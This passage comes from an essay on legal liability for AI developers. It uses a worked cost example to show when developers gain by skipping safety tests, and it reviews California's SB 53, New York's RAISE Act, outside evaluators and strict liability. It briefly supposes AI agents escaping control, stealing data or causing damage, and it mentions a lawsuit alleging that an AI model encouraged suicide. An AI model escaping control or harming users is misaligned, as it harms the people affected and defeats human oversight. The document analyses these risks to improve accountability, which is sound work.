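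Ramakrishnan bases this on economic reasoning and the history of toxic substances, not on data about AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results that could hurt them in court. Test records can also help a defendant. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that the company had cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed, which a company without tests could not have said. Ramakrishnan accepts that diligence can help a defendant, but he does not measure which effect is stronger.

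He would prefer regulation before harm occurs. The law would require leading developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and would empower officials or independent experts to check that they did so properly. In a 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature. He now writes that dangerous capabilities are emerging while knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage.

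### When ignorance pays

Suppose the developer of the archive agent is considering a new test that costs $100,000. The developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has a serious fault, which the test would definitely find. Fixing the fault would cost $1 million. If it weren't fixed, it would destroy the records of five clients, costing them $400,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the developer knew about the fault and ignored it, a jury would add $4 million in punitive damages. Assume for now that every client sues and that the court makes no mistakes.

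On average, testing and fixing costs $100,000 + 20% × $1 million = $300,000. Without testing, losses average 20% × $2 million = $400,000. The test is therefore worth running, but whether the developer runs it depends on who pays for the losses.

| The developer's choice | Its average cost under the own-results standard | Its average cost under the reasonable-testing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | $400,000 |
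| Test, and fix any fault | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Test, and ignore any fault | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

Under the own-results standard, the developer saves $300,000 by not testing, and its clients bear the losses. The reasonable-testing standard removes that gain because the court treats the developer as knowing what the test would have shown, so the developer saves $100,000 by testing.

In practice, some clients won't sue, some won't be able to prove what destroyed their records, and some courts will wrongly decide that the test was unnecessary. If the chance of having to pay for an untested fault is only 75 per cent, not testing costs the developer $300,000, the same as testing and fixing. Below 75 per cent, not testing is again cheaper. Cheaper tests and fixes lower this threshold considerably, to 10 per cent if the test costs $20,000 and the fix costs $100,000.

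Ramakrishnan considers several options, one of which is that a legislature could make up for the missed cases by increasing damages against developers that failed to investigate. If damages were doubled for untested faults, the 75 per cent threshold would fall to 37.5 per cent.

An incomplete fix can also make testing more expensive than not testing. Suppose the $1 million fix saves only four of the five clients' records. Compensating the fifth client raises the average cost of testing and fixing to $380,000, which is still less than the cost of not testing. But if the jury reads the test report, concludes that the developer knew its agent was dangerous and triples the fifth client's award, the average cost rises to $540,000. Not testing would then have been cheaper, even under the reasonable-testing standard. To prevent this, courts have to treat an honest but incomplete fix very differently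 from a decision to ignore the fault.

### Which tests were reasonable?

The reasonable-testing standard also requires courts to judge whether a test was worth running, given what was known before the accident. In the example, finding the fault saves $1 million, the difference between the losses and the cost of the fix. By the reasoning of the Hand formula, the $100,000 test is worth running if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault.

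In hindsight, the chance that a test would have found the problem will seem high. But the developer may have had a list of 40 possible tests at the same price, most with a 2 per cent chance of finding anything. If the court considers only the one test that would have worked, it blames the developer for failing to guess which one that was.

What other companies did is useful evidence of which tests were reasonable. Hand's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) used similar evidence about tugs without working radios. Four other tows took shelter from the same storm, partly because their masters had heard the morning's weather report. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for students, reproduces the passage on the radios.

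Only one company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand wrote that an industry "may never set its own tests" of prudence, but there was no settled custom for him to overrule. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so he could say that those who thought them necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

A court could reason in the same way if one AI developer routinely ran a test that its rival skipped. But a suitable radio was inexpensive, fairly reliable and obviously useful to a tug. A new AI evaluation may be none of these, and the company running it may only be trying it out. So the court should ask what the test cost and what it had found by the time the rival skipped it, as well as who was using it.

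Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further. After a catastrophe, a developer could face penalties, and its executives could be personally liable, if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable company used and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster. This would give courts a simpler question, but companies might copy a rival's weak tests just to avoid lawsuits.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed court decisions about products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. They found that compliance with a written standard is "almost never conclusive" and that breaking one is rarely enough to prove a case. Their sample is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to research and draft the article, so a lawyer should check its account of any particular case. But the main finding is consistent with Hand's view of custom.

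Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what competent development looks like. They also point out that AI standards have arrived unusually early, before people have had much experience of AI accidents. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that a company has a process for identifying risks, but not that anyone tested the archive agent with a full disk.

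The date of a standard matters too. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, the court held that a later standard did not prove what the industry knew earlier. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, another court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design was feasible. By the same reasoning, a testing standard published in 2027 might show that a developer could have run the test in 2026, but not that it should have known to do so.

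A developer that promises 20 tests and runs 15 may look worse in court than one that promises 10 and runs them all, which tempts companies to promise little. A court can reduce this temptation by considering which tests each company ran as well as whether it kept its promises.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a rule that would spare courts some of these judgements. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured person could reach a jury without proving which precaution was missing. Abungu's broader duty of care would also help cases reach a jury, but this rule would go further by letting the jury infer carelessness from the failure. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, and a developer with no tests would have little evidence to offer. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version would bring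 negligence closer to strict liability.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 limits a developer's ability to avoid learning about its models' risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

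Each developer writes its own plan, so it can choose easy tests. The law also covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing one client's tax records falls far below that threshold. A loss of control must be reported in itself only if it causes death or injury, so agents could escape and steal data without the developer having to report it.

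Still, a published plan is easier to challenge than a private one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the law. A plaintiff can also compare the plan with competitors' plans and make the argument from *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer with a weak plan may comply with SB 53 and still be negligent.

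The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that removed both provisions and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the amended Act is final and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

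Most of the amended act follows California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements, so New York could later ask for more detailed test results. But the amendments removed a section protecting employees who report safety concerns, which California's law keeps. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company cancelled a test. Congress could still override both laws, as the White House urged in March.

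Neither law requires the independent checking that Ramakrishnan wants. The main argument against stronger regulation is that regulators may fall behind fast-moving technology or come under the industry's influence, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warned in a 2024 article. They proposed keeping lawsuits alongside regulation, since courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient. A developer that knew of a better test could not then defend itself just by showing that it had run the required one.

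### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may run tests that a company would rather avoid, and keeps its own copy of the results. But Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main testing organisations and make up much of their staff. Some of these people probably still own shares in the companies. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to their models, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose its next project. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which week METR would examine.

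A law could deal with much of this by guaranteeing access and letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators. It could not easily remove the personal ties, because few people outside the industry have the necessary skills. Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of protecting non-profit testers from liability. An evaluator that missed a fault might otherwise be sued along with the developer, and so might avoid the riskiest models. But protected evaluators would have less to lose by being careless, so the developer should remain responsible for any fault they miss.

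### Protecting internal safety reviews

Many US states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical mistakes from use in lawsuits, so that doctors will speak openly. A legislature could do the same for AI developers. California's SB 53 gives them much less protection. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the originals for five years. Their incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but that exemption does not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copies.

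In the earlier example, full protection would help the developer whose fix saved four clients out of five. Without the test report, the jury would have less reason to award punitive damages, and the average cost of testing and fixing could fall from $540,000 to $380,000, which would make testing worthwhile again.

The same protection would help a developer that found the fault and did nothing. Fixing the fault at that point costs $1 million, while compensation would cost $2 million, so ignoring it would be cheaper if hiding the report reduced the clients' chance of winning below 50 per cent. The clients would lose their best evidence when the developer had behaved worst. The EU has moved in the opposite direction by requiring courts to presume a defect when a developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

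A narrower law could protect engineers' opinions and recommendations, but not the test results or the date when managers learned of them. The developer could lose that protection if it neither fixed the fault nor reported it to a regulator within, for example, 30 days. Engineers could then discuss a failure frankly, and clients could still prove that it happened. Some companies would still avoid tests for fear of the results, so the law would work best alongside a duty to test.

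### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harms caused by advanced AI. Under this rule, the developer in the example would pay for the lost records whether or not it had tested, so not testing would cost it $400,000. The court would not have to decide which tests were reasonable.

As Ramakrishnan describes Weil's argument, negligence law fails when harm comes from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", because the court cannot identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil also thinks plaintiffs will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented an injury, since nobody can trace the cause through a model's internal workings.

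Ramakrishnan disagrees on both points. He argues that releasing such an unpredictable model can itself be careless. He found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The developers who were sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions. He also notes that courts often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

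He thinks strict liability would at best partly stop companies from avoiding knowledge of their products' dangers. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and probably awards for pain and suffering. The company would also have more reason to avoid creating evidence that its product can cause harm, because proof of causation would be enough to make it liable. For example, when a developer lets people download a model, it keeps no record of how they use it, so the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to prefer this riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, the developer must also consider that a jury may find the choice careless.

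Strict liability also works badly for harms that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it some reason, because it may not have to pay at all if it takes care.

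Punitive damages, which Weil combines with strict liability, could reduce this problem if courts awarded them after smaller accidents. Suppose an agent escapes and causes $10 million in damage, and experts estimate that the same escape had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost of that worse outcome was $100 million, which a court could add to the award. The extra sum would depend on the danger and not on what the developer knew, so a developer could not reduce it by avoiding tests.

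However, a figure like 1 in 10,000 for a catastrophe that has never happened would rest largely on expert judgement, and so would the award based on it. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Unless courts or legislatures changed that rule, proof of what the developer knew would still increase the award, so the developer would still have a reason not to test for risks.
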